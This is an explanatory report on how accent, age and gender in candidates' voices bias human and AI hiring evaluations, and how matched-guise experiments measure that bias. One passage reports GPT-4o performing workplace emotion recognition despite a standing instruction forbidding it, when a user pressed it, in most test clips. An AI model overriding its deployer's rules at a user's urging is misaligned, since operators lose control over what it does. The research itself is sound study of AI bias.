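# Paralinguistic bias in speech-based AI: how accent, age and gender in the voice affect automated hiring decisions

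## From a recorded voice to a hiring score

Hiring software shows paralinguistic bias when it rates job candidates differently because of their voices, regardless of what they said. Paralinguistic cues are everything a voice conveys apart from the words, including accent, pitch, speaking rate, pauses, breathiness and steadiness. Employers use software to conduct spoken interviews, transcribe the recordings, score the answers and, in some firms, screen people out. A recording contains audible clues to the speaker's age, sex and origins, and US employment law, among others, forbids employers to base hiring decisions on those traits.

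Spoken AI interviews were common by late 2026. Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software, surveyed 1,347 people who recruit or hire staff in Australia, Germany, Ireland, Britain and the United States. *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that 52% of employers in the poll already ran structured AI interviews, and 73% either did or planned to within a year. These are a vendor's figures, and they cover such interviews however the software scores them. *Chattbot gör jobbintervjun* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that in the United States the tools started in mass hiring for shops and factories and have since spread to office jobs below management level. *Fireflies launches Voice Agents for screening, sales and support calls* (Stan, 2026) describes one product that makes screening calls, a use that EU law classes as high-risk, though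 the duties have been postponed to 2027.

AI can conduct job interviews without evaluating the applicants. *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026) describes a field experiment with 70,000 applicants in which AI voice agents conducted some of the interviews, while human recruiters evaluated every interview and made the hiring decisions. Automated voice bias becomes a problem when software also does the evaluating.

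### One recorded answer

Marijke, an invented candidate, is 62, comes from Utrecht and is applying for a customer-support job with a hotel chain. The interview software asks how she handled a bad day at work. She records a decent answer in English: "I logged every complaint and called the guest back within the hour." She doesn't mention her age or her country, but the recording contains good evidence of both.

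Much of Marijke's accent is in single consonants. *The Case for a Quantitative Approach* (Wagner, Broersma and colleagues, 2024) compared 41 Dutch speakers from the Netherlands and Belgium with 143 English speakers from the United States and Britain, all reading the same paragraph aloud. The researchers split the paragraph into 219 sounds. For each sound, they scored the difference between the Dutch and English pronunciations (1 for a different sound, 0.5 for a slight variant), averaged the scores over pairs of speakers, and ranked the results. For speakers from the Netherlands, the largest differences included ending "slabs" with an s instead of a z, starting "the" with a d, and saying "please" without the puff of air that English speakers put after the p. Dutch speakers tend to lose the vibration of the vocal folds at the end of a word, so Marijke's "logged" sounds close to "locked".

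Vowels also carry accent, through the resonances of the mouth and throat that distinguish one vowel from another. In *More foreign-accented but more comprehensible*, these resonances predicted how foreign a speaker sounded to Japanese raters. But an accent is always relative to a particular group of speakers. In Wagner and colleagues' study, the vowel in "snack" distinguished Dutch speakers from Americans but not from Britons, and the Britons departed from the textbook vowel more often than the Belgian speakers did.

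Accent also affects rhythm. Native English speakers shorten and weaken the vowel in words like "to", while Dutch speakers of English often pronounce it in full. *Acoustic Correlates of English Lexical Stress Produced by Chinese Dialect Speakers* traced part of a Chinese accent in English to stress habits carried over from the tone system of the speakers' own dialect.

Wagner and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which native listeners reliably distinguished foreign speakers from native ones using just 30 milliseconds of sound, the burst of a single consonant. In *Phonological Feature Posteriors and Cue-Specific Accent Perception in Hindi- and Tamil-Accented English*, several properties of the speakers' l sounds varied systematically, but only some of them affected how strong an accent listeners reported. A machine may well respond to a different subset, in which case human ratings of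 accent strength would be a poor guide to which speakers it penalises.

Age mainly affects the speed and steadiness of a voice. Skoog Waller and Eriksson (2016), in *Vocal Age Disguise*, recorded 36 Swedish speakers reading a short text. Women of 20 to 25 averaged 4.21 syllables a second and women of 60 to 65 averaged 3.54; for men the figures were 4.34 and 3.79. At those speeds, Marijke's sentence of about fifteen syllables takes 4.2 seconds, compared with 3.6 for a young woman. Pitch differed much less. The women's average was 200 vibrations a second (hertz) in the youngest group and 191 in the oldest, and the men's hardly differed. With only six speakers of each sex in each age group, the study could not have detected a small difference. Older voices also waver more from one vibration to the next and have more breath noise, according to *The Perception of Operational Sex Ratios by Voice*.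 It cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.85 between speakers' real ages and the ages listeners guessed.

Gender is the easiest trait to detect because men's and women's vocal anatomy differs. According to *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, men's vocal folds are typically about 16 millimetres long and vibrate at about 120 hertz, while women's are about 10 millimetres long and vibrate at about 200 hertz. Listeners hear the rate of vibration as pitch. The vocal tract above the folds is about 18 centimetres long in men and 15 in women. If the tract is treated as a plain tube, its resonances rise in inverse proportion to its length, so women's are about 20% higher. Pitch and resonance together account for 98.8% of the difference that listeners perceive between male and female voices. *Speaker Sex Perception from Spontaneous and Volitional Nonverbal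 Vocalizations* reports that listeners can tell a speaker's sex from a piece of vowel lasting less than two vibrations of the vocal folds, which is under a fiftieth of a second at ordinary pitches.

Listeners can still be wrong about the speaker. *Voice gender diversity* (Rosi and McGettigan, 2025) reviewed 45 studies that included transgender and non-binary speakers. Listeners often placed those speakers between male and female, or in a category that did not match their gender.

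Marijke could probably hide only a little of this. Skoog Waller and Eriksson asked their speakers to sound 20 years younger or 20 years older. The speakers changed their speed and pitch in a sensible direction, but listeners' estimates of their age moved by only three years on average.

### What each kind of system keeps

A transcript-based system discards nearly all paralinguistic information. Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text, transcribes the answer, and a language model scores the text. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) built such a system for their study *Invisible Filters*. They had 100 job seekers in India and 100 in Britain and Ireland answer five interview questions on video, transcribed the recordings with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and replaced names and cities with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, prompted to act as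 recruiters, then rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on questionnaire items for hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling, and the score was the average of the items. In a system like this, transcription removes Marijke's pitch, pace and unsteadiness, as well as her accent, except where it causes a wrong word.

A transcript still preserves a candidate's phrasing. The Indian transcripts in Rao and colleagues' study scored below the British ones on all four measures, and a gap remained after the researchers controlled for sentence length, range of vocabulary and readability. It is hard to say how much of this is bias, because the Indian group were students aged 18 to 23 from one university, while half the British group were 30 or older and may have had more to talk about. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to signal another gender, caste or region made no significant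 difference.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a text-only benchmark, varied the wording of interview answers under tighter control. Every language model it tested gave lower ratings to answers full of hedges such as "I think", but about half showed no significant bias against accent markers in the written answers. A transcript therefore still contains a good deal of information about the speaker, even without the voice.

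The second kind of system measures features of the recording that its designers chose, such as average pitch, syllables per second and the length of pauses. A statistical model then turns these measurements into a score, usually with weights learned from interviews that human raters had already scored. Some automated video interviews, in which candidates record answers for software to score, combine such audio measurements with analysis of the transcript and the video image.

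In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum, and age can affect it without being an input. Suppose the model adds three points out of 100 for each extra syllable per second, because the raters liked fast speakers. With Skoog Waller and Eriksson's averages, a woman in her early sixties scores two points lower than a woman in her early twenties for the same words. Average pitch brings in gender the same way and separates the groups more clearly, since the men's and women's averages in their data were about 70 hertz or more apart at every age. Marijke's pronunciation of th as d has no effect unless somebody decided to measure consonants.

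An audio language model receives the recording as long lists of numbers, without first converting it to text. He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, point out that this preserves intonation, emphasis, pauses and background noise. They also showed that a model can sometimes identify the speaker by voice. They collected recent clips of 12 public figures, discarded every clip that GPT-4o could attribute from the transcript alone, and asked the model who was speaking in the rest. When it gave an answer, it was right for 100% of the clips of Donald Trump, 64.4% of those of Barack Obama and 11.5% of those of the poet Ocean Vuong.

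A model that accepts audio cannot necessarily use everything in it. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, asked audio language models to identify the gender of speakers in matched recordings. Gemini Pro 2.5 was right 99% of the time and Voxtral 53.5%, which is close to chance. Two products that both "take audio" can therefore get very different amounts of information about Marijke, and a buyer would not learn that from the label.

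### Two routes to a changed decision

A candidate's voice can affect her score because the speech recogniser can get her words wrong. If she says "I logged every complaint" and the recogniser writes "I locked every complaint", the language model gives her a poor mark for a nonsensical sentence. The mark would be fair if she had said it. A recruiter who checks the transcript sees a muddled answer and no sign of an accent. Speech recognisers make more errors for some demographic groups than for others, so candidates from those groups are more likely to lose marks this way.

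The voice can also change the outcome when every word is understood correctly. He and colleagues had 43 synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" and asked GPT-4o whether each speaker should get a promotion. It recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices (13 of 20) and 34.8% of the female voices (8 of 23). The sample was small, and some variations on the test produced less bias or none. Accent can have a similar effect. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script.

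He and colleagues add that this variation could not have arisen in a transcript-based system, so they argue for giving a model the audio only where the task needs it. The claim holds as long as the recogniser returns the same words for all 43 voices. It probably would for clear synthetic voices speaking seven words, but it might not for Marijke on a laptop microphone, in which case the transcript-based system would also treat voices differently, through its transcripts.

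Transcription errors and bias against the voice itself need different fixes. Better speech recognition can stop a system from transcribing "logged" as "locked", but it will not correct a model that scores male voices higher. In a transcript-based system, an auditor can check for transcription errors by replacing the automatic transcript with a careful human one and scoring the answer again. If Marijke's score recovers, the recogniser was at fault. An audio language model produces no intermediate text to correct, so when it gives her a low score, an auditor cannot easily tell whether it mistook "logged" for "locked", reacted to her slow, older, Dutch voice, or both.

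### When delivery is part of the job

The voice matters in some jobs, although this report has so far treated it as something that should make no difference. Marijke, for example, has applied for a job talking to hotel guests on the telephone. If they can't understand her, she can't do the work, so the employer has a real interest in finding out whether they can. The same is true for interpreters, teachers and radio presenters, but hardly at all for bookkeepers.

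Having an accent is different from being hard to understand, but a tool can score accent and label the result as comprehensibility. In *More foreign-accented but more comprehensible*, Japanese raters heard proficient second-language learners speak their native Japanese, and the speech that sounded more foreign was also easier to understand. *Where does a ‘foreign’ accent matter?* used 1,699 questionnaires to ask listeners in Germany, Spain and Singapore separate questions about the speaker and about how understandable the speech was, for a lecture, an audio tour and a job pitch. An employer that uses a "communication" score could ask similarly separate questions of listeners who resemble its customers.

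A speech recogniser's error rate is a poor substitute for human listeners when judging how easily a candidate can be understood. Its errors depend heavily on which accents were in its training data, and a guest from Antwerp or Hamburg may have no trouble with a candidate who pronounces "the guest" as "de guest". Pace is also hard to score, because a slow speaker suits a caller whose English is weak but irritates one in a hurry.

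A matched-guise test, which plays the same words in different voices, can show that the voice changed a score. Judging whether it should have changed the score requires evidence from the job about whether agents with high scores resolve more calls, and whether the score predicts this equally well for Dutch and native speakers. If it predicts less well for one group, the score has measurement bias, no matter how relevant speaking is to the work.

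Employers in customer service also want warmth, but the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, with narrow exceptions such as medical use. Instructions look like an unreliable way to keep emotion out of an audio language model's output. He et al. tested GPT-4o in a workplace scenario with 174 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in a happy or an angry voice. A standing instruction told the model to refuse emotion recognition in the workplace, and a user's message pressed it to go ahead anyway. It refused for 43.1% of the clips. When the researchers supplied only the transcript, it refused every time.

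## How people judge candidates by their voices

Human interviewers also mark candidates down for how they sound, and when a company trains scoring software on interviewers' ratings, those lower marks become part of the training data. Researchers usually study this with matched-guise tests, in which volunteers listen to a short recording of an applicant and rate how willing they would be to hire that person. Most of these studies examine accent, fewer examine pitch, and very few examine age.

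### The size of the accent penalty

*Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier accent experiments. Spence's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes 27 studies with 4,576 participants in Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Portugal, Britain and the United States. The studies compared candidates who had a standard accent, the one a country accepts as the normal way to speak its language, with candidates who had another accent. Some of the candidates spoke Dutch-accented English.

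Listeners rated the standard-accented candidates as more hireable by 0.47 standard deviations, about half the typical spread of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen candidate with a standard accent would outscore an equally good one with a different accent about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. A cut-off can widen the gap in who advances. If an employer invites back everyone above a mark that 25% of standard-accented candidates reach, only about 13% of the others would reach it with equally good answers. The adverse impact ratio, which is the second rate divided by the first, would be about 0.5, and US practice treats anything under 0.8 as a warning sign.

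Two other meta-analyses produced nearly the same figure. *A Meta‐Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) estimated 0.46 from 41 separate effects and 7,596 participants. *Do ethnic, migration-based, and regional language varieties put applicants at a disadvantage?* (Schulte, Basch and colleagues, 2024) estimated 0.51 from 22 studies with 3,615 raters, and publication bias had little influence on the result. The three analyses probably include many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Schulte and colleagues also found that the accent penalty was far larger for perceived competence (0.70) than for warmth (0.17).

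Professional experience doesn't seem to reduce accent bias. Schulte's team found no evidence of smaller bias among human resources managers, or among raters who spoke a non-standard variety themselves (Freie Universität Berlin, *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants*, 2024). In *To hire or not to hire*, Kuyucu, Erden and colleagues (2026) similarly found that 391 Turkish-speaking university students preferred tutors with an American accent to tutors with a Turkish one, even for mathematics.

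The reviewers disagree about which accents put candidates at a disadvantage. Spence and colleagues found strong bias against foreign accents but none between regional ones, such as American and British English. Maindidze and colleagues found no significant difference between types of accent. An average over regional accents can also hide differences between particular accents and between groups of listeners. Accent Bias Britain's *Results* describes a UK survey in which listeners rated interview answers in five accents. Listeners over 45 rated two southern English accents, Estuary English and Multicultural London English, clearly below the other three, while younger listeners rated all five about equally. Among the older listeners in the South and Midlands, only those who cared little about appearing prejudiced rated the two accents lower.

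### Prejudice or difficulty in understanding

An employer could mark down an accent because the speech is hard to follow, which matters in a job like Marijke's, or because the accent identifies the speaker as an outsider and triggers stereotypes. Asking listeners which reason applies is of little use, because prejudiced listeners can say the speaker is hard to understand as a more acceptable explanation. Spence and colleagues instead compared studies to see whether the penalty was larger where listeners found the non-standard speakers harder to understand. They found no significant relationship, but the penalty did grow with the gap in perceived social status, which they measured through ratings of competence and intelligence. Maindidze and colleagues likewise found that stereotypes about competence predicted the bias and comprehensibility did not.

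Spence and colleagues found that the bias was stronger for jobs that involve a lot of communication, which fits the other explanation better. Maindidze and colleagues, with more data, found no such difference between jobs.

A more recent study found a strong link where the meta-analyses found none. Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich (2026), in *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency*, had 192 residents of Calgary listen to eight men answering the question "What makes you a good candidate for this job?" Half of the men were native English speakers and half were native Spanish speakers. Listeners rated the Spanish speakers' employability about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale. On average, a speaker who was 10 points harder to understand was rated about 4 points less employable, and once the researchers controlled for this, the strength of his accent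 made no reliable difference. Difficulty had a somewhat stronger effect on listeners who believed that an accent reveals a person's character and that speakers could change it if they tried.

Both findings may be right. A meta-analysis of this kind compares whole studies, and if most of them used speakers who were fairly easy to follow, there was little variation to analyze. Teló and colleagues could compare individual ratings, but they measured how easy the speech felt, which can depend on attitude. They cite an experiment in which listeners who got good feedback on a test featuring a strongly accented speaker then reported that the speaker was easier to understand. Difficulty also can't explain why gay-sounding men got lower employability ratings than straight-sounding men in Teló and colleagues' data, since listeners found the two groups about equally easy to understand.

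Another approach is to have listeners judge a skill that has little to do with speech. Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues (2025), in *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs*, tested 522 people in the United States on mathematics and verbal reasoning and selected 72 as "workers", half with a foreign accent. Another 1,472 people acted as employers and earned bonuses for judging the workers accurately. They saw each worker's age, gender, ethnicity and education, and heard a clip about the worker's taste in drinks and ice cream. Voice software gave all workers of the same gender the same voice. For some employers it kept the worker's pronunciation and intonation, and for others it substituted a neutral American accent.

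Hearing the accent lowered employers' estimates of an accented worker's score, relative to other workers, by 0.33 questions out of 15 in mathematics and 0.66 in verbal reasoning. It also lowered the pay they were willing to offer, by 3.0 cents (3.5%) for mathematics and 7.2 cents (7.9%) for verbal reasoning. Employers knew the mathematics test used very few words, so trouble with English is a poor justification for that gap. When employers could also see how the worker had done on five of the questions, the pay gap for mathematics disappeared, though the estimate was imprecise. The gap for verbal reasoning remained, at 10.2 cents.

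It is less clear whether the employers were wrong about the group. The accented workers scored lower, by 0.9 questions in mathematics and 0.8 in verbal reasoning, although with only 72 workers neither difference was statistically significant. Taveras and colleagues consider the employers' beliefs inaccurate because adjusting for each worker's real score barely reduced the penalty. But employers who knew only the correct group averages would also deduct the same amount from every accented worker, so strong workers would still lose money and adjusting for real scores would still change little.

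Accent also seems to matter to audiences who are not evaluating job candidates. *Public Speakers With Nonnative Accents Garner Less Engagement* (Zewail, Sepehri and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,367 TED talks and found that those by speakers with non-native accents got less engagement. According to *Why the voice behind the message changes how we perceive it* (2026), an Arizona State University interview with one of the researchers, these talks received fewer views and likes after controls for topic, sentiment, other vocal features and the speaker's fame, race and gender. Viewers have to click on a talk before they hear it, so some of the gap in views presumably came through sharing and recommendations, or from something the controls missed.

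The same team's experiments are easier to interpret. According to ESSEC Knowledge's *Does your accent shape your impact?*, a Canadian-Iranian speaker recorded a talk in a North American accent and again in a Persian one. American adults, 462 in the first experiment and 916 in a repeat, were less inclined to engage with the Persian-accented version. They found the speaker colder, less trustworthy and less competent, and the talk harder to process, which supports both explanations. Because the experiments used a single speaker, the result may partly reflect how well that person performed each accent.

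### Accent and gender

Spence and colleagues found that listeners preferred women with standard accents to women with other accents, but judged men equally whatever their accent. Spence suggests that people expect women to communicate well, so an accent they associate with poor communication counts against women more than men. Going by these findings, Marijke is at a disadvantage, as a woman with a foreign accent who wants a job talking to customers.

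For *Assessing language-based discrimination in Australia* (2025), Ksenia Gnevsheva of the Australian National University (ANU) and her co-authors had 153 listeners rate the employability of recorded speakers on three five-point scales. According to ANU's *‘Double disadvantage’*, there were 30 speakers, and the listeners were native English speakers, mostly professionals with degrees. Some speakers had English as their first language and came from Anglo, Cantonese or Lebanese backgrounds, while the others were native speakers of Mandarin or Russian. Background made no difference to the men's ratings, but among the women, Anglo speakers were rated highest and Russian speakers lowest. Anglo women also scored above Anglo men, according to ANU's *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women*, so whether a female voice helped or hurt a speaker's ratings depended on her accent.

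This study had looser controls than the others. The clips came from linguists' research interviews, so the speakers did not all say the same words. There were also only thirty speakers, about three for each combination of background and gender, so one dull or charming speaker could move a group's average.

Other studies suggest that men are sometimes penalised for their accents too. All of Teló and colleagues' speakers were men, and the Spanish speakers still lost 7 points. Maindidze and colleagues found that the penalty was larger for women, especially when most of the raters were women. In the Australian study, however, women rated the Mandarin and Russian speakers more favourably than men did, so it is still unclear how the listener's gender affects ratings.

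### Pitch and creaky voices

Most of the evidence on pitch comes from studies of leadership. In *Perceptions of Competence, Strength, and Age Influence Voters to Select Leaders*, participants voted for the lower-pitched of two voices 60% to 61% of the time when the candidates were men and 67% to 76% of the time when they were women. They also judged the lower voice more competent. *Preference for Leaders with Masculine Voices* extended the finding to leadership roles that people consider feminine. In *Voice-based assessments of trustworthiness, competence, and warmth in blind and sighted adults*, however, listeners rated women as more competent when their pitch was lowered and as warmer when it was raised. An employer who wants customer-service staff to be both competent and warm would therefore judge the same voice favorably on one trait and unfavorably on the other.

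The experiment closest to hiring concerns vocal fry, a low, creaking way of speaking that is common among young American women. Anderson, Klofstad and colleagues (2014), in *Vocal Fry May Undermine the Success of Young Women*, recorded seven women and seven men saying "Thank you for considering me for this opportunity", in their normal voices and in vocal fry. They played the pairs to 800 American adults, who preferred to hire the normal voice. The preference was slightly stronger for female speakers, and the 261 listeners who had hired or fired people judged no differently from the rest. Vocal fry lowered the women's average pitch from 204 to 188 hertz, so the general preference for low voices evidently depends on how a speaker lowers their pitch. The speakers were imitating vocal fry, and hearing the two versions side by side made the difference obvious, so the effect in a real interview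 may be smaller.

These experiments compared women only with women and men only with men, so they do not show whether employers prefer a man's voice to a woman's when both give the same answer.

### Older voices

There is much less evidence on vocal age. The study most like the accent experiments is *Impression Management in the Job Interview* (Gioaba and Krings, 2017). An actor in his early twenties played an applicant for a travel agent's job, using his normal voice for a 29-year-old and a slower, quieter, lower voice for a 51-year-old. The 515 students in the final sample rated the older applicant about half a standard deviation less hireable, roughly the size of the accent penalty. Emphasising achievements helped both applicants about equally, so the gap persisted.

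The voice may have contributed little to that gap. The students had also read a CV that gave the applicant's age, and the researchers excluded any student who got the age wrong. An actor may also exaggerate how an old person sounds.

Neumark (2020) found in *Age Discrimination in Hiring* that when real employers chose whom to interview from applications that did not reveal age, older applicants were not at a disadvantage. The disadvantage appeared at the interview, where employers could both hear and see them. Marijke's age may well count against her, but this evidence doesn't show how much her voice would contribute. In the voting study, participants judged the lower-pitched voices to be older and still voted for them, so sounding older is not always a disadvantage.

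### What a model can learn from human ratings

A scoring model trained on human ratings learns to predict the marks that raters would give. If raters deduct half a standard deviation for an accent, and the model's inputs contain information about accent, the model predicts their marks more accurately by making the same deduction. Experiments on human raters therefore give a reasonable guess at the direction of the model's bias. Close agreement with human raters is not evidence of fairness, because a model that copied their penalty would agree with them more closely than one that ignored it.

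Collecting more ratings for each recording does not solve this, because averaging cancels only the errors that raters do not share. Suppose these errors make up half of the variance in individual ratings, and the accent penalty is 0.47 standard deviations. Averaging ten raters removes most of these errors, so the scores vary less. The penalty stays the same in rating points but rises to about 0.63 standard deviations of the averaged score. The training data would look more reliable despite this larger relative bias.

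Roessel and Schoel (2019) found that when candidates had a strong accent, the quality of their arguments made no difference to how listeners evaluated them. Ratings like these have measurement bias. Adding points to every accented candidate's score would correct a uniform penalty, but here it would fix only the average and still not distinguish the good candidates from the weak ones. Roessel and Schoel also found an intervention that reduced the bias, which suggests that developers could improve the ratings before training a model on them.

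Human ratings are less useful for estimating the size of a model's bias, which depends on which features of the voice the model receives and on how closely its raters resemble the students and online volunteers in these experiments. Most of those participants judged short clips with no real job at stake. Software can also make mistakes that people do not, so an employer could not detect them by studying human raters. In *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026), the transcription accuracy of Apple's Siri and Google Assistant varied with the speaker's first language, while that of five human experts did not.

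## How experiments isolate and measure the effect of a voice

One recording cannot show whether software gave a candidate a low score because of her voice or her answer. A matched-guise test can separate the two causes, and linguists used such tests on people for decades before anyone tried them on software.

### The matched-guise test

In 1960 Wallace Lambert and three colleagues measured what Canadians thought of French and English speakers. They recorded four bilingual men reading the same philosophical passage, about two and a half minutes long, once in each language, and added filler recordings by two other men. Listeners heard all ten recordings, alternating between the languages, and thought each was a different man. Both English- and French-Canadian listeners rated the English recordings more favourably. Because the speakers and the passage were the same in both languages, the researchers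 attributed the gap to attitudes towards the two languages.

Experiments may not need to deceive listeners into thinking they are hearing different speakers. Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* describes a trial in Oman in which the listener was the speaker's nephew. He recognised his aunt in both Arabic and Baluchi, a minority language, but still rated her as much less educated and a bit more likeable when she spoke Baluchi.

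Few people can perform two accents convincingly, so many researchers record a different speaker for each accent, which linguists call a verbal-guise test. The accents are authentic, but the speakers also differ in pitch, pace and other vocal qualities.

To test software, researchers write a set of interview answers, produce each one in several voices, submit every recording with an identical prompt, and compare the decisions. If each recording goes into a fresh session, the model has no other version to compare it with. Submitting the versions together can change the result. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets in standard and African American English, either one at a time or in pairs with the same meaning, and found more bias in the pairs. A hiring tool that ranks a shortlist may therefore be more biased than a test on single recordings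 suggests.

### Real, synthetic and cloned voices

Some experiments use recordings of real people to capture natural accents. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 audio language models on recordings of 406 people with six different first languages, all reading the same English paragraph. With that many speakers, individual quirks mostly average out, but differences that affect a whole group do not. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (Onda, Fukayama and colleagues, 2026) used a collection in which the Americans had recorded in a studio and the Japanese speakers at various universities, with more background noise. A model that gave noisy recordings lower scores would have appeared biased against Japanese accents. The researchers cleaned up the recordings before using them.

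Text-to-speech software removes the noise and reads any script, but the quality of its accents depends on its training. Developers train most of these systems mainly on American English, according to *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026). *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one synthesiser to vary age and gender and another to vary accent. If accent has a smaller effect than age in such a design, the difference between synthesisers may be part of the reason.

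Voice cloning imitates a particular person from a short sample, so a researcher can produce a hundred answers in a real Dutch speaker's voice without recording her reading them. But the clone may not keep her accent. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. Their 67 listeners found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for the accented speakers. They also thought the accented clones sounded less like the people they imitated. Cloning probably softens strong accents, so experiments with clones would tend to underestimate the penalty for them. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026) cites a test in which speakers told recordings of themselves from clones with 87% accuracy, mainly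 by accent, rhythm and intonation.

Many researchers check the quality of their synthetic voices with UTMOS, a program that predicts how natural listeners would find a recording. Onda and colleagues found that UTMOS gave lower scores to real Japanese speakers of English when they were less proficient. Experimenters who discard low-scoring voices may therefore be discarding the strongest accents, and if all accents score equally, the synthetic ones may be too mild.

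It is safer to keep some real recordings as a check on synthetic ones. *Synthetic Twins* (2026) estimated how many real recordings a synthetic test set was worth when comparing Turkish speech recognisers. One set was worth only about 10, but this rose to between 70 and 122 after the researchers cloned speakers from a small real sample and, where the synthetic speech was still too easy to recognise, passed it through a real recording channel.

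### Four measures

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, and the adverse impact ratio divides it by the rate of the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 raises a warning. The same bias can produce different ratios depending on how selective the employer is. With the accent penalty from the experiments on human listeners, the ratio is about 0.5 for an employer that takes the top 25% of standard-accented candidates. An employer that takes 80% of them would also take about 64% of the accented candidates, for a ratio of 0.81.

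The mean score gap is the difference between the groups' average scores, often divided by the standard deviation so that researchers can compare tests with different scales. It doesn't depend on the cut-off score, but it doesn't show how many people biased scores would exclude.

All of these measures compare group totals. The Group Unfairness Score (GUS) compares decisions answer by answer. Wu and colleagues define it for a group *r* as

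$$\mathrm{GUS}(r) = \frac{1}{N(G-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{s \neq r} \left| p_{i,r} - p_{i,s} \right|$$

where *N* is the number of answers, *G* is the number of groups, and *p* is the probability that the model accepts answer *i* in a voice from a given group. When there are more than two groups, they report the highest value. With two groups and one yes-or-no decision per recording, GUS is simply the share of answers on which the decision changes with the voice.

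Suppose a model evaluates ten answers, each in two voices. It accepts answers 1 to 6 in voice A and answers 3 to 8 in voice B. Both selection rates are 60%, so the adverse impact ratio is 1.0. But the decision changes with the voice on four of the ten answers (1, 2, 7 and 8), so GUS is 0.4. The second row of the table shows a model with the same GUS and a very different effect on the two groups.

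| Accepted in voice A | Accepted in voice B | Selection rates | Adverse impact ratio | GUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1–6 | Answers 3–8 | 60% and 60% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Answers 1–8 | Answers 1–4 | 80% and 40% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

GUS therefore measures how sensitive a model is to the voice, and a high value is not evidence that one group is worse off. Sensitivity is still a problem for individuals. In the first row, a candidate with voice B who gives answer 1 is rejected because of her voice, and the benefit to another candidate with voice B on answer 7 does not make up for that.

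A low GUS is more informative than a high one, because with two groups the gap between selection rates cannot exceed it. In Wu and colleagues' interview results, the GUS for age and gender ranged from about 0.09 to 0.2, so the gaps could have been anywhere from zero to those values. *AudioTrust* (2025), a benchmark that Wu and colleagues cite for the measure, puts a plus or minus sign on its group scores to show which group the model favours.

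### Ruling out chance

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can accept a recorded answer on one run and reject it on the next. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this in text-based medical agents. When they gave one model each patient description ten times, its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. In an experiment that played each voice only once, such random changes would look like effects of the voice.

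Chance alone could easily produce the GUS of 0.4 in the example. If a model accepts an answer with probability *p* regardless of the voice, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1−*p*), which is 0.48 when *p* is 0.6. If the model always makes the same decision about the same recording, all four changes come from differences between the recordings.

Random variation can also hide a real bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that a difference in acceptance probability adds only its square to the expected rate of changed decisions. If voice A has a 60% chance of acceptance on every answer and voice B has 50%, decisions will differ on 50% of answers, compared with 49% from randomness alone, so a ten-point disadvantage raises the rate by only one point.

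They recommend a test that accounts for the direction of each change by counting the answers accepted only in voice A and those accepted only in voice B. If the voice makes no difference, a change is equally likely to go either way. The count is two against two in the first row of the table and four against none in the second. Chance would produce a split as uneven as four against none one time in eight, so even a 40-point gap in selection rates is weak evidence when it comes from ten answers.

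Experimenters can reduce the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks its most likely next word, but this works better for some models than others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where language models acted as judges, it reduced changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for another. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs also helps. With five runs, it removed 39% of the disagreement in Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model.

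Repeating the same recording is still too weak a baseline. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, 2026) tested tool-calling models at temperature zero. Reruns hardly changed their scores, but harmless rewording of the prompt produced typical variation 11 to 58 times as large. Two recordings of one sentence always differ slightly, so a model may react to that difference rather than to the accent. The experiment therefore needs a same-group baseline, such as two Dutch women of Marijke's age reading the same answer. If their scores differ as much as a Dutch woman's and a British woman's, the experiment has not shown an accent effect.

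An experiment also needs several voices per group. With one Dutch and one British voice, repeated runs cannot separate the effect of the accent from that of the individual speaker. Lin and colleagues addressed this with a permutation test. They randomly shuffled the speakers among the groups 10,000 times, recalculated their bias score each time, and checked whether the real grouping gave a higher score than the random ones. They shuffled speakers rather than individual clips because clips of the same person resemble each other, and treating them as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

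Their results show that a raw score can be misleading. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means the model's answers had the same distribution for every accent, one model scored 16.4 when suggesting hobbies and another scored 5.6. Only the 5.6 was statistically significant. Answers that vary a lot, as suggested hobbies do, can produce a high score by chance.

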